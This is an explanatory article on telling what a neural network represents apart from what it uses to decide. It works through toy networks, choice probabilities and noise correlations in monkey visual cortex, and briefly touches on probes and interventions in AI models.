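# How to tell what a network represents from what it uses to decide

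## What is the difference between representing something and using it?

A neural network, whether biological or artificial, represents a variable in the loosest sense when its internal activity depends on that variable. It uses the variable when that activity affects what the network does. The two usually occur together, but a researcher can record from a brain area or the middle of an AI model and train a classifier to predict a variable accurately from the recordings, even when the variable plays no part in any decision the system makes. Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, and people who study the insides of AI models now face it too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the two fields' histories and ask researchers in both to distinguish represented information from information that later computations use.

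### A network with two hidden units

The smallest example needs two inputs. Call them a and b, and let each be 0 or 1 on the flip of a fair coin. The network copies a into one hidden unit (a unit that sits between input and output), called unit A, and copies b into another, called unit B. Then it computes its output:

output = 1 × A + 0 × B

The weights 1 and 0 are the network's *readout*, which turns its internal activity into a choice. An experimenter who records unit B and trains a decoder on it will recover b every time. But unit B's weight is 0, so b never reaches the output, and replacing unit B's values with random ones would not change any output.

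In this version, the recordings give a hint that the network doesn't use unit B, because the unit matches the output only half the time, which is chance. If the network stays the same but b equals a on 80 percent of inputs, as can happen when two features of the world tend to occur together, unit B matches the output 80 percent of the time. Recordings would then show that unit B carries b perfectly and predicts the network's choice well above chance, even though the weight on it is still zero. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in the brain, where a stimulus causes both a neural response and a behaviour, but causes the behaviour through some other neural response.

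(The correlation muddies the other side too. A decoder trained on unit A will now guess b correctly 80 percent of the time, although nothing connects b to unit A. Pohl and colleagues use apples to make the point. If the red apples in an experiment are the ripe ones, a response to colour passes for a response to ripeness until somebody brings in an apple that is ripe and green.)

In another variant, a and b are independent again, and the output feeds back into unit B once the network has computed it, so that B = b + 2 × output. Unit B now takes values from 0 to 3. An odd value means b is 1, and a value of 2 or more means the output is 1. The unit therefore depends on b and predicts the choice perfectly, but these are separate pieces of information, because knowing b doesn't help in guessing the output. A brain response that monitors performance after a choice could look like this.

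### Four questions about one unit

These variants distinguish four questions that are easy to confuse. The variable of interest is a for unit A and b for unit B.

| | Does activity depend on the input? | Does it predict the choice? | Does the same information do both? | Does changing it change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unit B, inputs independent | yes | no | no | no |
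| Unit B, output fed back | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unit B, inputs correlated | yes | yes | yes | no |

A network uses a variable when changing the part of the activity that carries it, with all else held fixed, changes the decision as the variable's content predicts. A change in the decision isn't enough, because cutting the wire to the output or jamming unit A at 0 also changes the output. Writing a 1 into unit A produces a 1 and writing a 0 produces a 0, which shows that the network uses the variable a. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with a frog hunting worms. A stroke might disturb the frog's hunting, but not through anything the damaged tissue represented. Stimulating the right neurons, so that the frog strikes at a worm that isn't there, would work through what those neurons represent.

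Even if the last column settles the matter, the others are still useful, mostly because the last one is hard to fill in for a brain. Pohl and colleagues point out that many methods can silence a population of neurons but cannot write a chosen pattern into it, so neuroscientists have put a lot of ingenuity into learning as much as they can from recordings.

### Random dots and repeated stimuli

They rely mainly on noise. Suppose each hidden unit miscopies its input one time in ten, independently of the other. If the network receives the same input, a = 1 and b = 1, a thousand times, the output will be 0 on about a hundred trials, and unit A will hold a 0 on every one of them. Unit B makes about as many errors, but its errors are unrelated to the output. When the inputs vary and agree 80 percent of the time, unit B still matches the output on 69 percent of trials. When the input is fixed, unit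 B's state doesn't help predict the output, because repeating one stimulus removes any correlation between a neuron and the choice that arises from both responding to changes in the stimulus.

The best-known experiment built on this idea shows a monkey a patch of moving dots. On each update of the screen, some fraction of the dots shift in a common direction while the rest reappear at random places. This fraction is the *motion coherence*, and the direction goes from obvious to barely visible as it falls. The monkey judges which of two directions the dots are moving in and reports it with an eye movement to one of two targets. Huk and Meister (2012) explain in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* that the computer picks the coherent dots afresh at every update, so the monkey can't succeed by following a single dot and has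 to pool motion over space, and probably over time. Laboratories still use the task. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys make one eye movement to report that they have decided and a later one to report what they decided.

At zero coherence there is no right answer, but the monkey still has to choose, which makes repeated trials useful. *Exploring the Neurophysiology of Decisions* (Leon and Shadlen, 1998) shows 60 such trials for one neuron in MST, a motion-sensitive area of visual cortex. The neuron tended to fire more when the monkey went on to choose the neuron's preferred direction, though the display had no net motion in either direction. The standard measure of this effect is *choice probability*. However, freshly drawn random dots drift slightly one way or the other by chance, and both the neuron and the monkey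 can respond to that drift, so the correlated-inputs problem returns on a smaller scale. A strict repeat avoids this by replaying exactly the same dots, but it doesn't rule out feedback from the choice or noise that two neurons share.

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion. Each has a preferred direction, and its firing rises linearly with coherence when the dots move that way and falls, less steeply, when they move the opposite way. After a brief initial burst, the firing rate stays roughly flat for as long as the dots are on. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) are each active before eye movements to a particular part of the visual field. While the monkey watches the dots, an LIP neuron's firing climbs if the monkey is going to look at that part and sinks if it is going to look away, and both changes are faster when coherence is higher. When the monkey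 can answer whenever it is ready, the climbing firing rate reaches the same level just before the eyes move, whatever the coherence. Leon and Shadlen note that LIP activity can predict the monkey's choice, even a wrong one, seconds before the eye movement.

Perhaps MT supplies the evidence and LIP adds it up, but activity that predicts the choice is not enough to show this. Huk and Meister warn that finding a neural correlate of a process does not necessarily reveal the computation behind it. The toy network shows why, since unit A's activity would predict the choice, but so would unit B's if the output were fed back into it.

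### What fMRI measures

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in healthy people, so much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, the supply of oxygenated blood usually rises by more than the tissue consumes, and the scanner detects the difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022), in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, describe how vision researchers checked this signal against brain responses they already understood. In the human counterpart of MT, for example, the signal rises linearly with motion coherence, as average firing rates do in the monkey. But the response takes seconds to unfold, and in the primary visual cortex a small stimulus produces a blurred signal about 3.5 millimetres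 wide, although careful experiments can resolve finer structure.

It is also somewhat unclear what a change in the BOLD signal means. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of MRI scan, including scans of blood flow and blood volume, to calculate oxygen consumption while people did mental arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40 percent of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) where BOLD changed significantly, consumption appeared to move in the opposite direction. That figure is probably much too high. The consumption estimates vary so widely between participants that most voxels can't be classified as matching or mismatching, and among those that can, mismatches are rare where BOLD rises and common only where it falls. A rise in BOLD remains a reasonable sign of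 more neural activity, but a fall is harder to interpret.

The blurring is the bigger problem for telling representation from use. If a voxel measures only the sum A + B from the toy network with independent inputs, a decoder can use that sum to guess b correctly on 75 percent of trials, and the output equally often. The voxel looks like a place where b feeds into the decision, and you can't tell from the recording that two different units are responsible.

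### The same terms in an AI model

Researchers have far better access to the inside of an AI model than to the inside of a brain, and most of the terms have fairly direct counterparts. A *layer* is one step in a long sequence, and each step transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. *Activations* are the numbers a layer produces for a given input, and they correspond to firing rates in a brain. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a chosen variable, which is the same thing as a decoder. An *intervention* is a direct change to the activations, such as deleting part of them or replacing it with values computed on another input, to see how the output changes.

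Large language models may be especially prone to accumulating unit Bs. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, in which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, each layer adds its results to a running total called the *residual stream*. The activations at any depth therefore equal the encoded input plus everything the earlier layers have written. Unless a later layer cancels it, what an early layer wrote stays in the sum, where a probe will find it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can therefore carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

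### What counts as a representation

Researchers disagree about whether unit B represents b, mostly because they define "represent" differently. Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort these definitions into three levels.

The most permissive account treats representation as information, so an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence isn't spurious. That is enough for unit B to represent b. Machine-learning researchers use the word in roughly this way when they call a hidden layer a representation of the input. The account is easy to test, and it lets people compare networks without a philosophical argument first. But it also implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and it leaves no room for error, because a state that merely correlates with things can't misrepresent them.

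A middle position requires information that the system could use, because it bears on the system's goals, is in a format that later stages could exploit, or both. Unit B meets the format condition, since its format is very simple. But b is relevant to the task only when a and b are correlated, so whether the unit meets the relevance condition depends on the data, even though the network stays the same. Some would also require a path by which the information could reach the rest of the system, and a unit whose only outgoing weight is zero has no such path.

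The strictest definition requires that the information actually be used. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) holds that a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Unit B does not meet this definition. It also falls short under the framework of Pohl and colleagues, who look for four properties in a neural response: *sensitivity*, the share of the variable's uncertainty that the response removes; *specificity*, the share of the response's own variability that the variable explains; *invariance* to other features; and *functionality*, meaning that later processes get their information from this response. In the noiseless toy model, unit B scores a perfect 1 on sensitivity and specificity, and it is invariant because a makes no difference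 to it once b is fixed. It fails only on functionality, so a study that never tested functionality would report unit B as a clear case of representation.

The strict definition also has problems. Knowing what a part of the brain causes does not by itself settle what its activity represents. Decades after researchers found the part of a frog's brain that drives its strike at prey, they still argue over whether activity there stands for food or for small moving things. The strict definition also excludes information that will matter only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored information, though it guides none of their behaviour until they learn the language. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related objection to Harding (2023), who requires that a language model use the information to perform a given task. The objection is that tying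 representation to a task makes every claim about it less general. If the toy network were retrained to output b, unit B would start to represent b, even though nothing inside the unit had changed.

These different meanings do harm mainly when people switch between them. Baker and colleagues observe that neuroscientists who have shown only a correlation often call it a representation, and that readers then take the word to imply use downstream. At a 2024 conference, they informally polled a small and particular group, the visitors to their poster, on which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which level their published work operated at. Some researchers thought in terms of use but published in terms of information or usability, and none reported the reverse.

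## What does a neuron's correlation with a choice measure?

Choice probability measures a neuron's tendency to fire more before one choice than before the other when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose a monkey watches the same display of random dots seven times. An MT neuron that prefers rightward motion fires 12, 15, 18 and 20 spikes on the four trials where the monkey answers "right", and 10, 13 and 16 spikes on the three where it answers "left". Pairing each "right" trial with each "left" trial gives 12 pairs. The count of 12 is higher than one of the "left" counts, 15 is higher than two, and 18 and 20 are higher than all three. The "right" trial therefore has more spikes in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the choice probability is 9/12, or 0.75. A tied pair would count as half.

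Choice probability is the probability that a neuron responds more strongly on a random trial ending in its preferred choice than on a random trial ending in the other choice, with the stimulus held fixed. A value of 0.5 means no relation between response and choice, and a value below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to fire more before the choice it doesn't prefer. Only the ranking of the spike counts matters, so they can follow any distribution. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, explain the number as the success rate of an observer who sees the firing rates from two trials, one ending in each choice, and has to say which is which.

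### Choice probabilities in MT

Britten and colleagues computed choice probabilities for 299 MT neurons from four macaques, mostly by reanalysing recordings they had already published. The dots appeared for two seconds on each trial, at a place and speed that suited the neuron, and moved in its preferred direction or the opposite direction. In one of their clearer examples, the neuron's choice probability was 0.78 when the dots had no net motion and 0.75 when 6.4 percent of them moved opposite to its preferred direction.

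Most neurons were far below this. The average was about 0.55, or roughly 7 percent more spikes before a choice of the neuron's preferred direction. To get a firmer estimate, the researchers rescaled the spike counts so that they could pool trials from every neuron and coherence. This gave 0.557 for motion in the preferred direction, 0.553 for no net motion and 0.534 for motion in the opposite direction, all far too consistent across tens of thousands of trials to be due to chance.

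Choice probability is much harder to estimate for individual neurons. Britten and colleagues estimate that a reliable value requires about 100 trials of each choice, and only about a quarter of their neurons had choice probabilities significantly different from 0.5 when tested alone. Of those significant values, however, 84 percent were above 0.5. When the researchers computed choice probability separately for each neuron's odd and even trials, the two values had a correlation of about 0.5 across neurons, so some neurons really do have higher choice probabilities than others.

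They also checked whether chance drift in the random dots was influencing both the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice. In 24 neurons they mixed trials that replayed exactly the same dots with trials that used fresh ones, and choice probability was no different. A comparison between separate groups of neurons gave the same result. The drift must have a small effect in principle, but noise inside the brain seems to have a much larger one.

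In two further experiments, Britten and colleagues changed how useful the neuron was for the task. For 33 neurons, they moved the dots outside the receptive field, the part of the visual field the neuron responds to, and choice probability fell to slightly below 0.5. For another 45, they left the dots in place but had the monkey judge motion along an axis roughly perpendicular to the neuron's preferred one, and choice probability fell but stayed above 0.5. They took this as a sign that the monkey's decisions draw on whichever neurons are informative about the current task. They also concluded that the brain pools many neurons, because each one's relation to the choice was so weak.

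### Pooling neurons that share noise

Pooling alone does not explain two findings. First, averaging a hundred neurons with the same tuning and independent noise makes the signal ten times clearer than one neuron's, yet monkeys in these experiments were often no more sensitive to motion than a single good neuron. *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) raises this puzzle. Second, experimenters keep finding single neurons whose activity predicts the choice. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013) points out that a column of cortex about a millimetre across may hold more than 100,000 neurons. If the noise in each were independent, a single neuron's correlation with the choice should be too small to detect.

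Shared noise explains both. The *noise correlation* of two neurons is the correlation between their responses across repeats of the same stimulus. If each pair has noise correlation ρ and each neuron has a variance of 1, the average of N neurons has a variance of

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

When ρ is 0, this shrinks towards 0 as N grows. When ρ is positive, it never falls below ρ, because averaging can't remove noise that all the neurons share. Parker gives measured values of 0.15 to 0.18 for pairs of neurons during the motion task. At 0.15, a hundred neurons are about 2.5 times as sensitive as one, and a million are only 2.6 times as sensitive. The shared noise also affects the decision, so a neuron that carries some of it will tend to vary with the choice, even if it contributes very little to the decision itself.

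In 1996 Shadlen and colleagues built this idea into a simulation of MT. Their model compares the pooled activity of neurons preferring one direction with that of neurons preferring the opposite direction, and chooses the direction with the stronger response. According to Parker, correlations of the size found in MT led to estimates of 50 to 100 neurons in the pool. The simulation reproduced both the weak choice probabilities and the monkeys' modest sensitivity, but only with substantial extra noise at the decision stage.

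The model also treated the correlations as uniform, which *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (2013) calls an oversimplification. Researchers had to run more simulations to find the effects of other correlation patterns, until Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived a formula that covers any pattern.

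### From readout weights to choice probability

Write the responses of n neurons on one trial as r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and let the readout give neuron i a weight wᵢ. The readout adds up the weighted responses to produce a *decision variable*,

d = w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and the animal makes one choice if d is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Across repeats of one stimulus, the noise in the responses has a covariance matrix Σ. Its entry Σᵢⱼ measures how neurons i and j vary together, and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of neuron i alone.

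The *choice correlation* of neuron i, or CCᵢ, is the correlation between its response and d. Any correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it takes three ingredients. The covariance of rᵢ with d is w₁Σᵢ₁ + w₂Σᵢ₂ + … + wₙΣᵢₙ, which is the i-th entry of the matrix product Σw. The variance of rᵢ is Σᵢᵢ. The variance of d is w′Σw, where w′ is w written as a row, and this adds up the covariance of every pair of neurons multiplied by both their weights. Putting them together gives

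CCᵢ = (Σw)ᵢ / √(Σᵢᵢ w′Σw)

The neuron's own weight appears in only one term of the numerator, wᵢΣᵢᵢ. The other n − 1 terms depend on how the neuron covaries with the other neurons in the pool.

An experimenter can't observe d directly in a two-choice task, so the choice correlation, CC, must be converted to choice probability. The conversion assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the two choices are equally frequent. It uses two independent trials, with decision variables d₁ and d₂ measured from the threshold. Choice probability is the probability that the neuron fires more on the first trial than on the second, given that d₁ is positive and d₂ is negative. The first response minus the second has twice the variance of one response, so its correlations with d₁ and with −d₂ are both CC/√2, while d₁ and −d₂ are independent.

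A standard result gives the chance that three such Gaussian quantities are all positive: 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations, divided by 4π. Here that comes to 1/8 + arcsin(CC/√2)/2π. Dividing by 1/4, the chance that the two trials end in the required choices, gives 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(CC/√2). Haefner and colleagues' formula is the same thing in terms of the arctangent:

CP = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(CC / √(2 − CC²))

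When the choice correlation (CC) is small, the choice probability is very nearly 1/2 + (√2/π)CC, or 0.5 + 0.45 CC. The average choice probability in MT is 0.55, which corresponds to a choice correlation of 0.11. The square of 0.11 is about 0.012, so a typical neuron shares a little over 1 percent of its variance with the decision variable.

### A neuron that the readout ignores

Suppose the readout gives each of 100 neurons a weight of 1, each neuron has a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. For each neuron, (Σw)ᵢ is 1 for the neuron itself plus 99 × 0.1 for the others, or 10.9. The variance of d is 100 × 10.9 = 1,090. The choice correlation is 10.9/√1,090, or 0.33, which gives a choice probability of 0.65.

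An additional neuron could have the same correlation of 0.1 with each of the hundred but a weight of zero. Its covariance with d would be 100 × 0.1 = 10, compared with 10.9 for each of the hundred, so its choice correlation would be 10/√1,090, or 0.30, and its choice probability would be 0.64. Silencing it would not change the decision. The table repeats the calculation without noise correlations and with a much larger pool.

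| Neurons in the pool | Noise correlation | Choice probability inside the pool | Choice probability of an ignored neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.637 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Without noise correlations, only neurons that feed the decision would have a choice probability different from chance, as people first hoped, but in a large pool the difference would be tiny. Noise correlations make the difference large enough to measure, but they also produce it in neurons that don't contribute to the decision. This is the same problem as with the toy network's unit B, except that holding the stimulus fixed doesn't help here, because the correlation comes from inside the brain.

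A direction task involves two opposed pools of neurons rather than one, which changes the predicted choice probability. *A note on choice and detect probabilities* (Haefner, 2015) models a readout that subtracts the average of one large uniform pool from the average of another. Choice probability then depends only on how much more strongly neurons correlate within a pool than between pools. Noise that both pools share cancels in the subtraction. If neurons correlate at 0.15 within each pool and not at all between them, choice probability is about 0.62. That is well above the 0.55 that Britten and colleagues measured, but correlations between the pools, or extra noise in the decision, would lower the predicted value.

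In some other experiments, choice probabilities are higher than the model can easily explain. Parker cites values of 0.67 and above, which Shadlen and colleagues' model could reach with realistic correlations only if the pool had fewer than ten neurons. The two-pool formula would produce such values only if the two kinds of correlation differed by about 0.28. These high values are one reason researchers began to suspect that some of the choice signal is feedback from later stages of the brain.

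Britten and colleagues' two experiments show that the choice signal changes with the task, but the two-pool case suggests that an ignored neuron with the right correlations would behave in the same way. When the monkey judges motion at right angles to a neuron's preferred axis, the neuron's preference lies midway between those of the two pools. The neuron probably shares about as much noise with one pool as with the other, so its choice probability should be near 0.5 whether or not the monkey uses it. Likewise, a neuron whose receptive field is far from the dots probably shares little noise with the neurons that respond to them.

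### What the correlations still reveal

Choice probabilities constrain the readout when combined with other measurements. If an experimenter has measured the whole covariance matrix Σ, the choice correlations give one linear equation per neuron, which together determine the readout weights w up to a common scale. Multiplying each choice correlation by the neuron's standard deviation gives a list proportional to Σw, and multiplying that list by the inverse of Σ gives w up to that scale. In the earlier example, this would give equal weights for the hundred neurons in the pool and zero for the correlated neuron outside it.

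The method requires precise estimates of choice probability. The ignored neuron's choice probability is only 0.013 below the others', while the standard error of an estimate from 100 trials of each choice is about 0.04. Σ is also hard to measure, because it has an entry for every pair of neurons, including neurons that no electrode reached. The method could work well in small pools with distinctive correlations, but with thousands of similar neurons, many different sets of weights will usually fit the data.

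Haefner and colleagues also found a test that doesn't require the noise correlations. Let f′ᵢ be the rate at which neuron i's average response changes with the stimulus, and σᵢ its standard deviation. The best linear readout for telling apart two similar stimuli has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying these weights by Σ cancels the inverse, so that Σw is just f′, and the correlations between neurons drop out of the numerator. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* puts the result in a convenient form:

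CCᵢ = ϑ / ϑᵢ

Here ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold (the smallest stimulus difference it can reliably detect), and ϑᵢ = σᵢ/f′ᵢ is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron i. If ϑᵢ is four times ϑ, the neuron's choice correlation should be 0.25 and its choice probability about 0.61. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* gives the intuition that if an animal decodes its neurons efficiently, its choices should correlate most with the neurons that carry the most information.

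Britten and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern. Across all their neurons, choice probability correlated with the neuron's threshold at −0.33, so more sensitive neurons tended to have higher choice probabilities. The correlation was −0.56 in two of the monkeys and a negligible −0.07 in the other two. The correlation in the first pair is some evidence for a roughly efficient readout. It is much weaker than the strict proportionality that the theory predicts, though noise in the estimates of choice probability would account for some of the difference.

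The exact ratio also relies on the assumption that noise in sensory neurons mainly limits the animal's accuracy, which *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* calls the "sensory noise" hypothesis. If much of the noise enters later, choice correlations remain proportional to sensitivity but all fall below ϑ/ϑᵢ. The pattern across neurons is therefore a better test of the readout weights than the absolute values.

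Even a perfect match would not show which individual neurons the brain reads. Suppose that neuron B is a noisy copy of neuron A, with A's signal, A's noise and some extra noise of its own. The best readout ignores B, since B adds nothing to A. But B still has a high choice correlation, equal to ϑ/ϑ_B, the value the theory predicts for a neuron in an optimally decoded population.

A neuron can also contribute to a decision without its activity correlating with the choice. Suppose only B carries the signal, and the noise in A and B has equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The best readout is then 2B − A, which uses A to cancel part of B's noise, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up the surroundings. With both variances set to 1, the covariance of A with this decision variable is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so A's choice probability is exactly 0.5.

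Parker recalls a principle from his earlier review with Newsome that variation in a set of neurons must at least predict the animal's judgements before it is worth asking whether those neurons support perception. This seems a sensible rule for choosing which brain areas to study. The noise-cancelling case is a counterexample for single neurons, although nobody has shown that it is common in sensory cortex.

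### When one choice is more likely

So far we have assumed that the two choices are equally frequent, which usually requires a stimulus with no right answer. Experiments also include many easier trials, and researchers have often averaged or pooled choice probabilities across them, assuming that choice probability doesn't depend on the stimulus. Britten and colleagues had found no significant effect of coherence. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) shows that choice probability should depend on the stimulus, and that the effect is easy to miss.

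Let p be the proportion of trials on which the animal makes choice 1. For the small choice correlations typical of single neurons,

CP ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) h(p) CC

where h(p) = exp(−z²/2) / (4p(1 − p)), and z is the point below which a proportion p of a standard Gaussian lies. When the choices are equally frequent, h is 1 and the earlier formula returns. As the stimulus favours one choice, the animal makes the other only when d has strayed unusually far from its average, so the gap in d between the two kinds of trial widens and choice probability moves further from 0.5.

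The factor is 1.04 when the choices split 70 to 30 and 1.22 when they split 90 to 10. A choice probability of 0.55 would therefore rise only to 0.56 at the 90 to 10 split, where the rarer choice also provides very little data. Chicharro and colleagues estimated how choice probability changed with p within each neuron and then averaged the profiles, so that large differences between neurons wouldn't hide the effect. In Britten and colleagues' recordings, they found what they describe as preliminary evidence of the predicted rise.

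They also found patterns specific to particular cells, which are lost when each neuron's choice probability is averaged into a single number. These patterns can arise because the choice correlation changes with the stimulus, for example when the excitability of a whole population drifts from trial to trial. Such a drift multiplies every neuron's average response by a common factor, so a stimulus that drives two neurons harder also increases the variability they share, and Σ changes even if the readout weights do not. Chicharro and colleagues cite earlier work in which these shared fluctuations explained 75 percent of the variability in MT neurons' responses to drifting gratings. A model that included the fluctuations reproduced the main features of the cell-specific patterns.

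Haefner had suggested using the dependence on p to test whether choice signals flow forward from sensory neurons to the decision. The 2021 derivation shows that h itself, at least, can't provide this test, because the factor appears whenever a threshold turns a continuous d into a choice, whether the neuron influences d or d influences the neuron. Observing the rise is therefore evidence for a threshold, but not for either direction of influence.

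### Selective readout or shared noise?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that choice probabilities in a large population require noise correlations. They disagree about whether the readout also has a detectable effect on choice probabilities. Parker thinks that the size of a neuron's choice signal mostly reflects how strongly the neuron correlates with the pool, so it is not a secure basis for conclusions about the neuron's own contribution. He proposes that experience links cortical neurons into small groups, or "micro-pools". When a task recruits some members of a group, the others are recruited with them and show choice signals too.

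The other camp points to patterns that seem hard to explain without a selective readout. The most useful test comes from neurons in MSTd, the dorsal part of MST, that signal heading, the direction in which an animal is moving. They respond to heading through both vision and the vestibular system, the inner ear's organs of balance and motion. *Congruent cells* prefer the same heading in both senses, while *opposite cells* prefer opposite headings, such as rightward by balance and leftward by sight. When monkeys judged whether they were heading slightly left or right of straight ahead, congruent cells had choice probabilities above 0.5 whichever sense was available. Opposite cells tended to be above 0.5 when the monkey relied on balance. When it relied on vision, they tended to be below 0.5, meaning that they fired more when the monkey chose the heading they did not visually prefer.

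Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated two explanations. In the *pure-correlation* model, the readout does not use opposite cells, but they share noise with congruent cells that have the same vestibular preference. In the *selective-decoding* model, opposite cells share almost no noise with congruent cells, and the readout always counts their spikes as evidence for their vestibular preferred heading. This strategy is odd because, with vision alone, those spikes count toward the wrong heading. Gu and colleagues suggest that it may help an animal judge its own heading when other things in the scene are also moving.

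Both models reproduced the odd pattern. In a version of the pure-correlation model based on the tuning of 129 real neurons, the opposite cells had average choice probabilities of 0.62 for balance and 0.37 for vision, even though the model ignored them. A researcher who saw those values in a real brain could easily take them as proof that the animal reads opposite cells by their vestibular preference. Gu and colleagues had to use other data to tell the models apart.

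The noise correlations of 127 pairs of MSTd neurons depended on how similar the two neurons were in both visual and vestibular tuning, as the selective model assumes. A fit that used both was significantly better than one that used vestibular tuning alone. When one cell is congruent and the other opposite, the two influences nearly cancel, so the pair should share little noise. The direct evidence for this is weak. Among these mixed pairs, the estimated slope relating noise correlation to similarity in vestibular tuning was close to zero, but its confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.27, which includes the slope of 0.19 found in matched pairs.

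Trials that offered both senses together separated the models more sharply. In the pure-correlation model, the choice probabilities of the opposite cells formed two clusters, one well above 0.5 and one well below. In the selective model they formed a single cluster around 0.5. The real neurons also formed a single cluster. The selective model better matched the correlation between a neuron's choice probability and its threshold, which was −0.65 in the data, −0.67 in the selective model and −0.41 in the pure-correlation model. Choice probability can therefore rise with sensitivity to some degree even in a model that ignores half its neurons, which is another reason to interpret that relation cautiously in MT.

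Finally, Gu and colleagues compared how well each model and the monkeys could judge heading. The figures are average thresholds, so smaller is better.

| | Balance only | Vision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2.03° | 2.12° | 1.44° |
| Pure-correlation model | 2.16° | 1.24° | 1.10° |
| Selective-decoding model | 2.33° | 2.40° | 1.58° |

The pure-correlation model is much better than the monkeys at judging heading by sight. The selective model is worse, and so closer to the monkeys, because its opposite cells interfere. Its success is partly built in, since the weight on opposite cells was adjustable and an intermediate value happens to equalise performance across the two senses. But the same value also produced the right choice probabilities, which the adjustment didn't guarantee. Extra noise somewhere in the visual pathway might raise the pure-correlation model's thresholds to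 the monkeys' level, though it wouldn't obviously merge the two clusters.

Together, the results make a fairly good case that the readout helps shape choice probabilities in MSTd, but they don't show that choice probabilities will reveal the readout in other areas. Gu and colleagues also ran a hybrid model, in which opposite cells contributed to the decision and shared noise with congruent cells according to their vestibular tuning. Its choice probabilities looked much like those of the pure-correlation model, as if the readout weights on the opposite cells hardly mattered. MSTd may be an unusually favourable case, because its opposite cells can reverse the sign of their choice signal and seem to share little noise with the congruent cells around them.

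## Does choice-related activity cause the decision?

A neuron that fires more before one choice than before the other may help cause that choice, but other causal relationships could also explain the difference. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, diagram these possibilities. In the *feedforward* diagram, noise in the neuron affects the choice. In the *feedback* diagram, the choice affects the neuron because the areas that form the decision send signals back to sensory cortex. In the *common-input* diagram, a third factor affects both the neuron and the choice. In the *loop*, the neuron and the choice affect each other.

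| | Does the neuron predict the choice? | Would changing the neuron change the choice? | Would changing the choice change the neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | yes | yes | no |
| Feedback | yes | no | yes |
| Common input | yes | no | no |
| Loop | yes | yes | yes |

Recordings fill in only the first column, which is the same for all four. Suppose a neuron's response on each trial is either high or low. In a feedforward version, it is high on half the trials, and the monkey answers "right" on 60 percent of the high trials and 40 percent of the low ones. In a feedback version, the monkey settles on "right" half the time, and the response is then high on 60 percent of the "right" trials and 40 percent of the "left" ones. Either way, 30 percent of all trials are high and "right", 30 percent are low and "left", and each of the two mismatches accounts for 20 percent. More trials wouldn't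 distinguish the two mechanisms, because both produce the same data.

A common input can produce the same data too. Suppose a hidden coin flip favours either "high and right" or "low and left", and the neuron follows it on 75 percent of trials while the choice independently follows it on 70 percent. The neuron and the choice then agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 of trials, as before. An experimenter who could record the hidden input could test this diagram by checking whether the neuron and the choice are unrelated once the input is fixed. In practice, as Macke and Nienborg point out, most of a neuron's inputs come from unrecorded cells.

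Some common inputs would not raise the average choice probability across a balanced population. For example, a monkey's motivation drifts over a session and could affect both its neurons' firing rates and its answers. But a general rise in firing would affect neurons that prefer upward motion and neurons that prefer downward motion alike. If the monkey also happened to answer "up" more often at those times, the upward-preferring neurons would have choice probabilities above 0.5 and the downward-preferring neurons below 0.5, averaging about 0.5. An average clearly above 0.5 requires an input that favours the neurons on one side of the question, such as the noise that similarly tuned neurons share.

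### What timing adds

Feedback from a decision can't arrive before the decision has begun to form, so researchers have looked for clues in the time course of the choice signal. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, compared it with how the monkeys' reliance on the stimulus changed over time. Two macaques judged whether a patch of dots looked near or far while the researchers recorded from V2, an early visual area. The apparent depth came from *disparity*, the small difference between the images in the two eyes, and the disparity changed at random on every video frame for two seconds.

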